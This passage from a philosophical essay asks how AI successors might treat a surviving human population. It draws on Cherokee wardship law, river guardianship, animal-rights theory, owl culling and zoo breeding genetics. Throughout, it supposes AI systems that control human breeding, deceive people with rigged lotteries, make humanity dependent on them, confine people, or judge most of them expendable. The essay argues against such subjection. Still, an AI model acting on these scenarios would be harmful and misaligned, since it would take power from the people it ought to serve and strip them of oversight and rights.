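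A master might have self-interested reasons to give up some power. In *Dominating Nature*, Brennan uses Hegel's story of a master and a slave to argue that mastery over nature will not ultimately satisfy people, and that a kind of equality is needed. This argument would help a human remnant only if AI successors wanted the recognition that Hegel's master wants, and they might not.

### The Cherokees as wards

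The Cherokees' history shows what can happen to wards when their guardian wants their land. In 1828 and 1829 Georgia passed laws that divided Cherokee territory among five of its counties, annulled Cherokee law, and barred Cherokees living in the territory from testifying in cases involving a white person, unless that person lived there too. The Cherokees had a constitution, courts and schools, and the United States had promised in treaties to protect them. By the Cherokees' account, two earlier presidents had refused to let Georgia take the land by force, but President Andrew Jackson told them he had no power to protect them. They asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia.

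In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the U.S. Supreme Court could not hear the case because the Cherokees were not a foreign state. If they had suffered wrongs, he wrote, "this is not the tribunal which can redress the past or prevent the future". He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He compared them to wards because they were weaker, not because he thought them incompetent. Doctrine of Discovery's *The Marshall Trilogy* quotes him accepting that the Cherokees were a distinct political society "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". Their dependence was still one of his grounds for denying them a hearing.

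Justice William Johnson, who agreed with the result, was franker about the guardian's interests. He wrote that the United States had always looked on Indian land as a future acquisition. Hunters would move on when the game ran out, but farmers would multiply and become attached to the soil, so the guardian would lose its hope of getting the land if its wards did well as farmers.

The Court soon heard a related case, brought by a man from Vermont whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour. In his 1832 opinion, which Milestone Documents' *Worcester v. Georgia* reprints, Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Despite the ruling, the army drove most of the Cherokees west to what is now Oklahoma in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

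Later courts treated the weakness of the tribes as a source of federal power. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court relied on the tribes' status as wards to uphold a law that let federal courts try serious crimes on reservations. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), it allowed Congress to override a treaty about tribal land without the tribe's consent. A note added to the report of the 1831 case mentions a smaller indignity, that tribes could fell timber while improving their land but not merely to sell it. The doctrine sometimes helped tribes, because a guardian has duties. In the twentieth century, some tribes won damages from the United States for mismanaging their property.

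The United States was a bad guardian, and a defender of guardianship could say that this was the only problem. But the Cherokees had no way to get a better guardian, and their safety had depended on who happened to be president. On Pettit's account, that dependence made them unfree even under the presidents who protected them.

### Kittay on dependence

Taken strictly, Pettit's account also seems to cast doubt on relationships nobody could do without, such as a child's dependence on its parents. The American philosopher Eva Kittay thinks dependence can be compatible with dignity. Her daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that dependence is a normal part of human life, since everyone starts out helpless and most people need care again later. For Kittay, Sesha has worth because she is, like everyone else,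 "some mother's child", whether or not she can reason or look after herself.

Kittay also distinguishes unequal power from domination. A carer has much more power than the person she cares for, but on Kittay's view she dominates that person only if she uses her power against their interests and for no legitimate purpose. Kittay asks how someone uses power, while Pettit asks who can control it. In ordinary life the two questions often have the same answer, because a good carer usually works where relatives, inspectors and courts could step in if she mistreated someone. A human remnant might have nobody other than its guardians who could step in.

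Most people in a human remnant would also differ from Sesha because they could run their own lives. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree that dependence is not demeaning in itself. But they think it is wrong to treat individuals as dependent in matters where they are capable of meaningful autonomy, or to make them dependent in the first place. We may hold back a drunk who is walking too close to a cliff, or override a child's fear of an injection, because the interference is brief and leaves the person free to live independently afterwards.

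Being competent to run one's own life doesn't depend on how clever others are, so AI guardians could not justify taking charge of us by arguing that, compared with them, all human adults are children. A patient who understands enough to decide may refuse an operation, even if her surgeon understands it far better, and she keeps that right when the hospital hires a better surgeon. Donaldson and Kymlicka make a similar point about countries. Some countries have murder rates almost a hundred times higher than others, yet we would not allow Japan to put Honduras under its protection to make Hondurans safer. Hondurans have an interest in leading their own way of life, even if it is more dangerous.

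### The guardians of the Whanganui River

Guardianship can also raise the standing of a ward. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person as part of settling the Whanganui iwi's historical claims against the Crown. Two people hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, which acts and speaks for the river. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one of them and the government nominates the other. The first two were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. The office represents neither the Crown nor the iwi, according to the Whanganui Chronicle's report on their appointment.

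The guardians speak for the river without owning it. The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river, and nobody may sell or mortgage them. The guardians must act in the river's interests and publish an annual report, and the Auditor-General audits them. They serve three-year terms, and the two nominators can remove them by agreement.

But the guardians can refuse much less than the term "legal person" suggests. People may need the guardians' consent to use the riverbed, but they don't need it to take water from the river, dam it or discharge into it. Existing private property rights and water permits continue. Public officials must take the river's status into account in decisions that affect the river, but they keep their discretion. The group that draws up a strategy for the river's health includes one member from Genesis Energy, an electricity company.

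Unlike a river, people can already speak for themselves, so an AI system that spoke for them might drown them out. The iwi may therefore be a better model for a human remnant than the river. The Act records their saying "I am the River and the River is me", and it gives them a say in who the guardians are and whether they stay. If people living under AI successors could nominate half of their guardians, and every appointment needed their consent, they would have more control than the Cherokees had in 1831. They would still want more protection than the river has, since a guardian who can object to a dam but cannot stop it offers little.

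### Citizens, residents and sovereign neighbours

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that all animals have a right not to be killed or harmed for human benefit, and that our further duties to them depend on how they live with us. They describe three relations, each of which could be a model for how AI successors relate to people.

*Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) argues that domesticated animals should be fellow citizens, with a claim to such things as public health care. Their rights and duties would be those of human citizens, adjusted for ability as we already adjust them for children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. In *Political Animals*, an essay introducing their newer book *Animals and the Right to Politics*, Donaldson and Kymlicka add that people must share power with these animals. On some farm sanctuaries, for example, the staff watch how animals use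 the place and respond to what they seem to want, perhaps by digging a larger pond.

Human citizens of an AI society could ask for much more than a protected habitat, and they might get excellent medicine and a vote. But AI systems could outnumber them by billions, and if citizenship were adjusted for ability, a fifty-year-old human could have only the rights of a five-year-old.

Donaldson and Kymlicka use the term "denizens", meaning residents without full membership, for squirrels, crows and other animals that live among people without joining their society. In the GBS Schweiz interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka compares them with migrant workers and with isolationist religious groups such as the Amish. He says we should not attack these animals or drive them out, but we don't have to protect them from every danger. Keeping the sparrow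 in his back yard safe from hawks, for example, would require putting it in a cage.

Some people might like to live under AI successors on these terms, in towns that kept their own customs and had few dealings with the systems around them. Their homes would be secure, but they would have no claim to the successors' medicine. Someone else might decide where the roads and power stations went. Donaldson and Kymlicka's newer essay tries to address this by separating the government of a society from the government of a place. Groups that live apart socially can still govern shared land together, and the essay cites treaties of the Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe peoples of North America as examples.

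Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals should have sovereignty over their own territory. Sovereignty, in their view, protects a way of life against conquest, displacement and alien rule, so lions and gazelles can share it even though one preys on the other. Outsiders may help in an emergency, for instance by vaccinating animals against a new disease that would devastate them, but they should not feed wild animals permanently. If people guaranteed a species its food, its numbers would rise and other species would suffer. People would then have to manage those species too, until the wilderness became a zoo. Donaldson and Kymlicka also say that trust between people and wild animals depends on respecting the animals' right to tell us to "get lost".

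On this model, AI successors could stop a plague in human territory and then leave. But Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, argues that sovereignty obscures what human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals, and he suggests a status based on that of protected states. AI successors would similarly have to restrain other AI systems and keep their factories' pollution from drifting across the border. Yet the Cherokees also had a protector, and Johnson cited a treaty that let that protector manage all their affairs as it thought proper.

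Another contribution to the debate on Donaldson and Kymlicka's essay, GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals*, points out that sovereign states are equal in one more respect, as sources of international law. It is hard to see how a herd of elk could be. People could be, because they can negotiate a treaty and complain in writing when the other side breaks it. This makes sovereignty a better model for a human remnant than for wild animals, at least if people can still support themselves. Those who preferred life among AI systems could move and become citizens. (Reserves for uncontacted peoples keep outsiders away from groups that have signed no such treaty.)

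### What separates protection from subjection

People living under AI successors need some control over how the successors use their power, whatever the relationship is called. The most important forms of control are a veto, a right of appeal, a right of exit and the ability to replace a guardian.

A veto would let people refuse what a guardian wanted to do to them. It would have to cover their bodies, their children and the land they live on, since a guardian that controlled breeding and movement would control nearly everything else. It would not need to cover what AI successors did among themselves. The Cherokees had something like a veto on paper, because the cession of their land was supposed to be voluntary, and in 1819 they resolved to cede no more.

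An appeal is useful only if someone independent of the guardian hears it and can make the guardian obey. The Cherokees got no hearing in 1831, and a favourable ruling in 1832 did not stop their removal.

Leaving a guardian's care requires somewhere to go and the means to live there. Domesticated animals mostly lack both, which is why Donaldson and Kymlicka doubt that many could leave human society soon. People whom AI guardians had always fed might have a legal right to leave but starve within a month if they did. A guardian that took this right seriously would make sure some people kept farming.

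Replacing a guardian also requires a different candidate. The nominators of Te Pou Tupua can look for another person, but replacing an AI system with a copy of itself would achieve little.

Not everyone needs to hold all of these powers personally. A small child has no veto, but a court can remove a bad guardian, and the child will eventually grow up and leave. Sesha needs other people to complain for her. A capable adult should have at least a veto over what happens to her own body and home, and an independent institution to enforce it. She should also be able to leave or to help choose a different guardian. AI successors that gave people none of these powers would be holding them in subjection, even if everyone was well fed and kindly treated.

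A human remnant could not force AI successors to respect any of these powers, so on Pettit's account some domination would probably remain. The successors could reduce it by dividing authority among systems that could not easily act together. For example, the system that ran a town's water supply should not also hear complaints about it. Small countries already rely on larger ones to restrain one another, but small countries can usually offer something in return, which a human remnant might not be able to do.

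## The good of the species against the good of its members

Guardians who cared about *Homo sapiens* as a species might treat people very differently from guardians who cared about each person. Conservationists face a similar choice with animals, and they sometimes kill large numbers of one species to save another.

### Barred owls and spotted owls

The northern spotted owl (strictly a subspecies) lives in old forests near the Pacific coast of North America. Loggers cut down much of its habitat, and in the twentieth century a competitor, the barred owl, arrived from the east. Barred owls may have been able to cross the Great Plains because settlers planted trees there and put out fires. They are larger and more aggressive than spotted owls and eat a wider range of prey, so they drive spotted owls out of the remaining forest.

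In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a strategy that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls in Washington, Oregon and California over thirty years. That averages 15,000 a year, less than 0.5% of North America's barred owls. Animal welfare groups sued to stop it. Some members of Congress tried to cancel it, but the Senate rejected their resolution by a wide margin in October 2025.

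There is good evidence that shooting barred owls helps spotted owls. In an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021, spotted owl numbers fell by about 0.2 per cent a year where people removed barred owls, and by about 12 per cent a year where they didn't. At the faster rate, the population would halve in less than six years. But barred owls move in from elsewhere, so people would have to keep shooting them.

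The barred owls have done nothing wrong, and each can presumably suffer as much as a spotted owl. If every owl's life mattered equally, it would be hard to justify killing hundreds of thousands of barred owls to save a much smaller number of spotted owls. The strategy therefore depends on the value of preserving the spotted owl as a species.

Humans could be in the position of either owl. A human remnant of a few thousand would resemble the spotted owls, and AI successors who cared about species might go to great trouble to preserve it. But eight billion people are more like the barred owls, because they are numerous and are driving rarer species out of their habitats.

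### Leopold and Callicott

Leopold's essay *The Land Ethic* objects to conservation that relies on economic motives. He doubted that more than 5 per cent of Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals had any economic use. He thought the rest were still "entitled to continuance" because they belong to the biotic community, meaning the living things of a place and its soil and water. He judged an action right if it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of this community, and wrong if it tends otherwise.

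The American philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this into a thorough holism in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). He argued that the land ethic is a third position in a dispute between people who think only humans count morally and people such as Singer who think every animal that can suffer does. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* explains that in this version, only the biotic community has value for its own sake, and the value of its members depends on what they contribute to it. Callicott therefore thought that killing white-tailed deer could be a duty where the deer were damaging their surroundings. He also thought honey bees had a greater claim to moral attention than rabbits, because so much else depends on bees.

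On this view, an animal's value also depends on how rare its species is. Callicott wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer is "inversely proportional" to the population of its species. This fits the clifftop kākāpō rescue, since people wouldn't go to such trouble for a common bird like a sparrow, and it also supports shooting barred owls to protect the rarer spotted owls.

Callicott then applied the rule to people, suggesting that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for the difference in size. There are probably about a million bears, which implies roughly two million people, compared with the more than four billion alive at the time. He also cited the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who opposed sending rescuers into wilderness areas for injured hikers and remarked that he had not heard of any shortage of people. By that reasoning, an injured hiker would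 have a stronger claim to rescue if nearly everyone else had died.

Callicott pointed to Plato to show that such a view could count as ethics, since Plato put the good of the city above that of its citizens. Plato's *Republic* recommends a rigged lottery for choosing mates, so that people who do badly in it will blame chance instead of their rulers. AI successors with a plan for human breeding could deceive people in the same way.

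The land ethic probably would not give AI successors much reason to keep humans. Most ecosystems functioned without people for millions of years, and many would recover faster if people left. People bred in captivity by AI successors might count for even less. Callicott called farm animals "living artifacts" because people have bred them to be docile and dependent. He contrasted them with enslaved people and caged cheetahs, who are captives but could live freely. Humans captured by AI successors would at first resemble the cheetahs, but after thousands of years of breeding for docility, their descendants might resemble sheep. A better holist reason for keeping humans would be that the species itself matters, regardless of its effect on ecosystems.

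### Regan and Sagoff

The American philosopher Tom Regan called the land ethic a kind of "environmental fascism" because it would sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (first published in 1983), Regan (2004) argues that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memories and expectations, and what happens to it matters to it. Regan cautiously applied the term only to mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, but later argued there was abundant reason to include birds. On his view, nobody may deliberately harm such a being just because others would gain more than it lost.

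Regan supported efforts to protect endangered animals, but not because they were endangered. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012), he says each animal has the same rights against poachers and people who destroy its habitat, whatever the size of its species' population. He worried that campaigns for rare animals would encourage people to think trapping common ones was harmless. If barred owls have the rights he describes, shooting them to save spotted owls is wrong.

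Regan's view would protect all eight billion people, and it would bind AI successors as much as humans, since it concerns how any moral agent may treat others. But it offers no reason to keep humanity going for the sake of the species. If the last thousand people chose to have no children, they would violate nobody's rights.

In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (1984), the philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that nobody can consistently be both an environmentalist and an animal liberationist. He says environmentalists want to maintain populations, so most individual animals are "completely expendable" to them. He also argues that animal rights cannot explain why people protect endangered species, because a whale does not acquire rights when whales become rare. Regan had suggested that respecting the rights of every individual in a biotic community would preserve the community, but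 Sagoff disagrees. The spotted owl is evidence for Sagoff's view, since it would probably keep declining even if people stopped harming spotted or barred owls.

Sagoff also argues that concern for individual animals has absurd consequences. A cod may produce a million young, but in a stable population only one of them, on average, survives to replace each parent. If animal suffering creates a duty to relieve it, he says, we ought to turn national parks into farms, heat the animals' dens and feed birds soya protein that looks like worms. Singer could reply that such schemes would probably do more harm than good. But AI successors that cared only about suffering could treat people in a similar way. They might look after everyone, including the billions not needed for the species to survive, but move them from dangerous towns into comfortable captivity. Regan's principle that nobody exists as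 a resource for others doesn't obviously rule this out, because the successors would be acting for the people's own benefit.

### Compassionate conservation

The argument between Callicott and Regan has since spread from philosophy into conservation biology. In *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*, Wallach and colleagues (2018) warn that the urgency of preventing extinctions can lead conservationists to act without enough thought. They defend compassionate conservation, which asks conservationists to value individual wild animals for their own sake and to begin from the principle "first, do no harm". Its supporters usually oppose killing animals to protect other species.

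Critics replied that this approach would make conservation less effective. Just Conservation's *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation* (2019) argues that climate change, pollution and habitat loss call for a focus on species and ecosystems, and equally on people who depend on wild resources. *Consequences Matter* argues that compassion should extend to populations and species as well as individuals, and warns that the approach could have perverse results. For example, if rats reach an island and begin eating seabird chicks alive, conservationists who refuse to poison the rats avoid killing anything themselves, but the chicks still suffer.

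*The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* argues that compassion itself can lead someone to support harmful policies. Conservationists often face tragic situations in which every choice harms some animal, and a compassionate person may then choose the lesser harm. This is a good reply to the view that compassion always forbids killing. It supports the owl strategy less, though, because someone moved only by compassion for individuals would have to explain why the harm to 450,000 barred owls was the lesser one.

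Wallach and colleagues (2020) reply in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* that their critics' objections express human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a separate and higher moral status than all other species. They conclude that the real dispute is whether to recognise some animals as persons. This is unfair to some critics, since someone can think that owls matter a great deal and still accept killing some owls to protect others. But Wallach and colleagues are right that conservationists treat people differently, since nobody proposes killing people who move into spotted owl habitat.

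Most conservationists therefore combine holism about animals with individual rights for humans. AI successors could follow this precedent in two ways. They could continue to give every human individual rights, or they could reserve those rights for their own kind, as humans did, and manage people for the sake of the species. Human practice does not show which interpretation is right, and the choice could determine whether billions of people live.

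### Callicott's later view

When the philosopher Dale Jamieson criticised Callicott's 1980 essay in 1998, Callicott called it "infamous" and said that he had already written a corrective to its excesses. He defends a more moderate position in *The land ethic*. The critic William Aiken had concluded that the original ethic gives humans a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of humanity. Callicott agrees that such an ethic would be monstrous, but replies that Leopold meant the land ethic to add to older duties, not to replace them. Someone who recognises duties to the biotic community must still respect human rights, just as someone who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties to her parents.

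When these duties conflict, Callicott applies two rules. The first gives duties to older and closer communities priority over duties to newer and more distant ones. The second gives priority to duties that arise from stronger interests, and it can reverse the result of the first. For example, parents may put their own children first, but they should not buy them luxuries while other children in the town go hungry.

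Callicott tests the rules on an earlier conflict over the spotted owl. The philosopher Gary Varner had argued that if duties to humans come first, an environmentalist would have to vote against protecting the owl's forests whenever this would put 10,000 loggers out of work. Callicott answers that the owls face extinction, while the loggers face a loss of income for which they can be compensated. The second rule therefore favours the owls. He says that if saving the trees required killing thousands of loggers, the loggers would come first.

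That is the right answer, but Callicott's rules don't clearly lead to it. He also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazi occupation of France. Callicott thinks the student should fight, because the destruction of France would be worse than his mother's despair. So in his view, the survival of a whole can outweigh something that matters greatly to one person. If a species is also a whole with an interest in surviving, as Callicott seems to assume, he needs to explain why that interest can't outweigh a logger's life.

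The first rule creates a further difficulty for the conservation precedent, because whom it puts first depends on who does the preserving. Humans come first on Callicott's view because he is addressing humans. An AI successor's closest community might be other AI systems, with people in a wider and more distant one. The second rule would still forbid it to kill people for trivial gain, but might not forbid it to kill them to save thousands of other species. So even if Callicott has avoided Aiken's conclusion for humans, it could still apply to AI successors. They would avoid it only if they saw themselves as members of the human community, perhaps because humans had made and taught them.

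### How many people the species needs

If AI successors wanted *Homo sapiens* to survive for a thousand years with most of its present genetic variation, but did not otherwise care about people, they would need very few of them.

A population loses variation by chance, because some gene variants happen not to be passed on. Geneticists often measure variation by how likely it is that two copies of a gene, picked at random from the population, will differ. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so a population of Ne people carries 2Ne copies. If we pick two copies in the next generation, the chance that both descend from the same earlier copy is 1/(2Ne), and in that case they will be identical unless one has mutated. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2Ne) of the variation it started with, and after *t* generations

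share of variation retained = (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

If a generation lasts 25 years, a century is four generations. To keep 90 per cent of its genetic variation over a century, a population can lose at most about 2.6 per cent per generation. The loss per generation is 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, so Ne must be at least about 19. Over a thousand years, or forty generations, the population can lose only about 0.26 per cent per generation, which requires an Ne of about 190.

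The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and constant numbers, that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. The real population usually has to be much larger than Ne, partly because it includes people who are too young or too old to have children, and partly because some adults have many more children than others. Unequal numbers of breeding men and women also lower Ne, which is then four times the number of breeding men multiplied by the number of breeding women, divided by their total. For example, ten breeding men and ninety breeding women have an effective size of 4 × 10 × 90/100, or 36.

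Population crashes have a lasting effect because the lost genetic variation does not return when numbers recover. If a population has an effective size of 1,000 for three generations and 50 for a fourth, its effective size over all four is about 174. In a 1995 survey of wild species, the geneticist Richard Frankham found that effective size averaged about a tenth of the number of individuals. At that ratio, an effective size of 190 would require 1,900 people.

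AI successors could maintain enough genetic variation with far fewer people if they controlled reproduction. If every couple has exactly two children, the effective population size is nearly twice the number of breeding adults, so about 95 adults could be enough for a thousand years. Successors who cared only about genetic variation, and wanted to use as few resources as possible to maintain it, would therefore have a reason to take decisions about having children away from people.

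Keeping 90 per cent of the genetic variation still leaves a species at risk. If a variant makes up one in every hundred copies of a gene, there is about a 68 per cent chance that none of 19 people picked at random will carry it. A small group is also vulnerable to a single epidemic or fire. Conservation biologists long used an effective population size of 50 as a guide for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 for keeping a species able to evolve. Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 that both figures should be at least doubled.

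Published estimates for humans mostly come from studies of space travel, and they vary with what the researchers wanted the population to withstand. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people could sustain a starship's population for 6,300 years, under strict rules about who could have children with whom. Jean-Marc Salotti estimated in 2020 that 110 people could survive on Mars, based on whether they would have enough working hours to meet their needs; he did not assess whether they would keep enough genetic variation. For a voyage of about 150 years, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended in 2014 between 14,000 and 44,000 people, allowing for disasters and freer choice of partners.

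Even 44,000 people would be only about one in every 190,000 now alive. They would not have to come from all over the world, because any one population contains roughly 85 per cent of human genetic variation. AI successors could preserve most of that variation by saving people from a single large city, even if every other population died out. Frick's concern for flourishing would require more people, as would a concern for languages and crafts, but no species-level reason examined so far would clearly require billions.

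### The people who are not needed

A reason to preserve the human species is no reason to spare people the species can survive without, though it is no reason to kill them either. Similarly, a zoo's breeding programme gives its managers no reason to keep a healthy animal whose genes they already have. If this were the only reason to preserve people, any advantage, such as more land for power stations, would be enough reason to kill those the species could spare. A holist who cares about ecosystems as well as species might even see reducing human numbers as a duty, as the Fish and Wildlife Service's strategy reduces the number of barred owls.

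Sandler and Crane list a large population among the things a species might have an interest in, so AI successors who accepted their list would have some reason to keep more people. A larger population is also less likely to die out by accident. But each extra million people reduces that risk by less than the one before, and successors could reduce it with fewer resources by dividing a small population among several places far apart.

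The obvious remedy is to add individual rights. Callicott mentions one such view, which Shrader-Frechette calls hierarchical holism. It puts strong human rights first, duties to the environment second and weaker human interests last. AI successors who held this view could close a golf course to protect an endangered frog, but they could not kill people to protect it. If they also had a reason to preserve humanity as a species, they would have to ensure that some humans existed in the future without violating the rights of anyone alive.

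This would prevent a massacre, but it might not prevent a decline. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation, falling from eight billion to about 2,000 after 22 generations, or 550 years. AI successors would violate people's rights if they forced them to have so few children, but it is less clear that they would if they made childlessness pleasant and child-rearing expensive. A reason to preserve the species would require them to stop the decline eventually, but perhaps only when a few thousand people were left.

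The two parts of a mixed view can also conflict when the population is small. Suppose only 200 people remain, and one woman who doesn't want children carries many gene variants that nobody else has. If the survival of the species can outweigh her refusal, as the survival of France outweighed a mother's despair, she loses control of her own body when the successors value her most. If her right comes first, the species may lose those variants, and if enough people make the same choice, humanity will end. The second result is easier to accept. Few people think falling birth rates would justify forcing anyone to have children now, and an AI successor's wish to preserve humanity doesn't seem a better justification.

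A mixed view can therefore protect the billions of people who are not needed for the species to survive, but only if it puts rights before the good of the species. Anyone who hopes that AI successors will hold such a view needs an argument that people have those rights. Conservation practice does not provide one, since the people who shoot barred owls do not think the birds have a right to live.

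## Zoos, captive breeding and reserves

Zoos that breed rare animals manage individuals for the good of the species. They decide which animals breed, where each one lives and sometimes which ones die. AI successors that kept *Homo sapiens* in a small space could use the same methods on people.

### How zoos run a breeding programme

One zoo can seldom hold enough animals to sustain a species, so zoos pool theirs. For each species, a coordinator keeps a studbook, a register of every animal's parents, offspring and moves between zoos. The coordinator uses it to recommend which animals should breed together, which should move and which should be on contraception. American zoos managed 303 species and subspecies through such programmes in 2011. In *Captive for Life* (2021), the legal scholar Irus Braverman compares the programmes to control towers directing the traffic of animals.

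Coordinators try to avoid losing gene variants, so they prefer to breed from animals with few relatives in the population. They measure this by kinship. The kinship of two animals is the chance that two copies of a gene, one picked at random from each animal, come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 0 for unrelated animals, 1/4 for full siblings, and 1/2 for an animal with itself. In a population of *n* animals, the mean kinship of animal *i* is

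mkᵢ = (fᵢ₁ + fᵢ₂ + … + fᵢₙ)/n

where each f is the kinship between animal *i* and one member of the population, itself included. Suppose there are ten animals. One with no relatives has a mean kinship of 0.5/10, or 0.05. One with three full siblings has a mean kinship of (0.5 + 3 × 0.25)/10, or 0.125, so the coordinator would rather breed from the first. By this standard an animal can be too successful. A male condor named Xol-xol, who entered captivity in 1982, has fathered 44 offspring, according to The Peregrine Fund's *New Wings Over Arizona*. Each new chick of his has dozens of half-siblings and so adds little to the population's variety.

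Zoos often fail to carry out these plans. *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of American programmes in which zoos fulfilled 57 per cent of recommendations to transfer animals and only 20 per cent of recommendations for particular animals to breed. AI successors could presumably carry out a breeding plan for people much more thoroughly, but that would not make the plan more acceptable.

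Breeding programmes also produce more animals than they need. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius because the European programme already had plenty of giraffes with similar genes. A British wildlife park offered to take him, but the zoo thought the place should go to a genetically more valuable giraffe. Staff dissected him in front of visitors and fed parts of him to the lions. The zoo could have given its giraffes contraceptives, but its scientific director, Bengt Holst, argued that these have harmful side effects and that breeding is part of an animal's natural life.

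Nuremberg Zoo killed twelve Guinea baboons in July 2025. The zoo's *Baboon Population Management* (2025) explains that the group had grown to 43 in an enclosure designed for 25, and that crowding had led to more fights and injuries. Contraceptives meant to be temporary had left females permanently infertile. Since 2011 only two other zoos had taken any of the baboons, 16 in all, and the zoo knew of no safe place in West Africa to release the rest. Staff and outside scientists chose which animals to kill based on factors such as age, sex and fitness, and ruled out pregnant females.

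Euronews (2025) reported that animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint against the zoo's managers and that one group called the killing avoidable. In *Baboon killing*, the German Animal Welfare Federation accused the zoo of using species protection as an excuse, since nobody intended to release these baboons. The zoo answers that a captive population could supply animals for release if safe habitat becomes available.

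Both zoos let their animals breed partly for the animals' own sake and then killed some of the offspring. Zoos that rely on contraception kill fewer animals, but they stop many from ever raising young. A keeper with a fixed amount of space has to prevent births, move animals out or kill some. AI successors that fixed the size of a human settlement would face the same choice, unless the residents limited their own numbers.

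### What captive breeding has achieved

The California condor would almost certainly be extinct without captive breeding. Only 23 were left in 1982, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery*, and by 1987 biologists had captured every wild one. Releases began in 1992. The Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026) lists 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 of them in the wild.

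Wild condors still don't breed fast enough to replace the birds that die. In 2025 their nests produced 16 fledglings and 22 free-flying birds died, so the wild population grew only because staff released 46 birds from captivity. Lead poisoning caused half of the wild deaths since 1992 whose cause is known. The condors swallow the lead when they eat animals that hunters have shot. In Arizona and Utah, field staff manage every wild bird, and The Peregrine Fund expects much less federal money for that work from 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

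Biologists call a species conservation-reliant if it can persist in the wild only while people keep managing threats they cannot remove for good. J. Michael Scott and colleagues introduced the term in 2005. In 2010 they judged that 84 per cent of the species they examined on the US endangered list would need such management even after their numbers had recovered.

AI successors could make people conservation-reliant too, for instance by warming the climate with their power stations until crops failed without artificial cooling. The successors could then truthfully say that humanity would die out without them, but they would have caused the threat themselves, as hunters endanger the condor by using lead ammunition. A better remedy would be for the successors to build their power stations differently, just as the better remedy for the condor is for hunters to stop using lead.

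Smith and colleagues traced 95 species of animals and plants that at some time since 1950 had survived only in human care. By 2022, 12 of these had wild populations again, 11 were extinct, and the other 72 still lived only in places such as zoos and botanic gardens. The European bison did best and is no longer classed as threatened. The Pinta giant tortoise of the Galápagos was among the extinctions.

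Many of the captive populations are too small to be safe. Of 30 animal species whose numbers Smith and colleagues could find, only six had more than 1,500 individuals and half had fewer than 500. Long captivity can also change a species, since animals that cope well with cages leave more offspring. The Socorro dove, from an island off Mexico, has spent about 37 generations in captivity. For humans, 37 generations of 25 years each would take more than nine centuries.

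### The arguments about captivity

In *Against Zoos* (1985), Dale Jamieson argues that there is a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity, because it stops them from gathering their own food, forming their own social order and behaving in ways natural to them. Only important benefits that we cannot get in any other way could justify captivity. He thinks amusement is plainly not important enough. Films could teach most of what zoos teach, and perhaps so could empty cages with signs explaining why they are empty. Few zoos do serious research, and a few large breeding centres could preserve species better than hundreds of city zoos.

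Jamieson also doubts whether preserving a species justifies confining its members. Keeping the last mountain gorillas in a zoo, he writes, "smacks of sacrificing the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla". Finally, he objects that zoos teach visitors that animals exist for human purposes. Much of his evidence about conditions dates from the 1970s, and the best zoos have improved since then. But his presumption against captivity doesn't depend on that evidence, because even clean and spacious enclosures confine animals.

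In a later essay, Jamieson keeps the presumption but says more about animals that are already captive. According to the teaching notes *Dale Jamieson, "Zoos Revisited"*, he regards them as refugees from a disaster that people caused, and thinks we owe them the highest standard of treatment and should not even consider killing surplus ones. He also thinks captivity is more tragic for animals born in zoos because they have never known freedom, and he rejects the suggestion that they therefore lose nothing. The same would be true of people whose families had lived under AI keepers for generations.

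In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), the philosopher Lori Gruen defines a captive as a normally functioning adult whom others confine and control, and who relies on them for basic needs. She asks what is wrong with captivity when it causes no suffering. She favors the view that directing one's own life is part of what makes a life good, not just a means of getting what one wants. If it were only a means, a keeper who supplied everything a captive wanted would do nothing wrong. Gruen thinks many animals direct their own lives, since they choose companions, store food and form alliances.

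Gruen adds that captivity can violate an animal's dignity without causing obvious suffering. Her example is a circus bear dressed in an apron, walking on its hind legs and pushing a toy pram. Its trainers make it perform to suit their taste and treat its own way of behaving as worthless. Gruen would end captive breeding, but she accepts that many captive animals could not survive release, so she thinks keepers should at least stop humiliating them.

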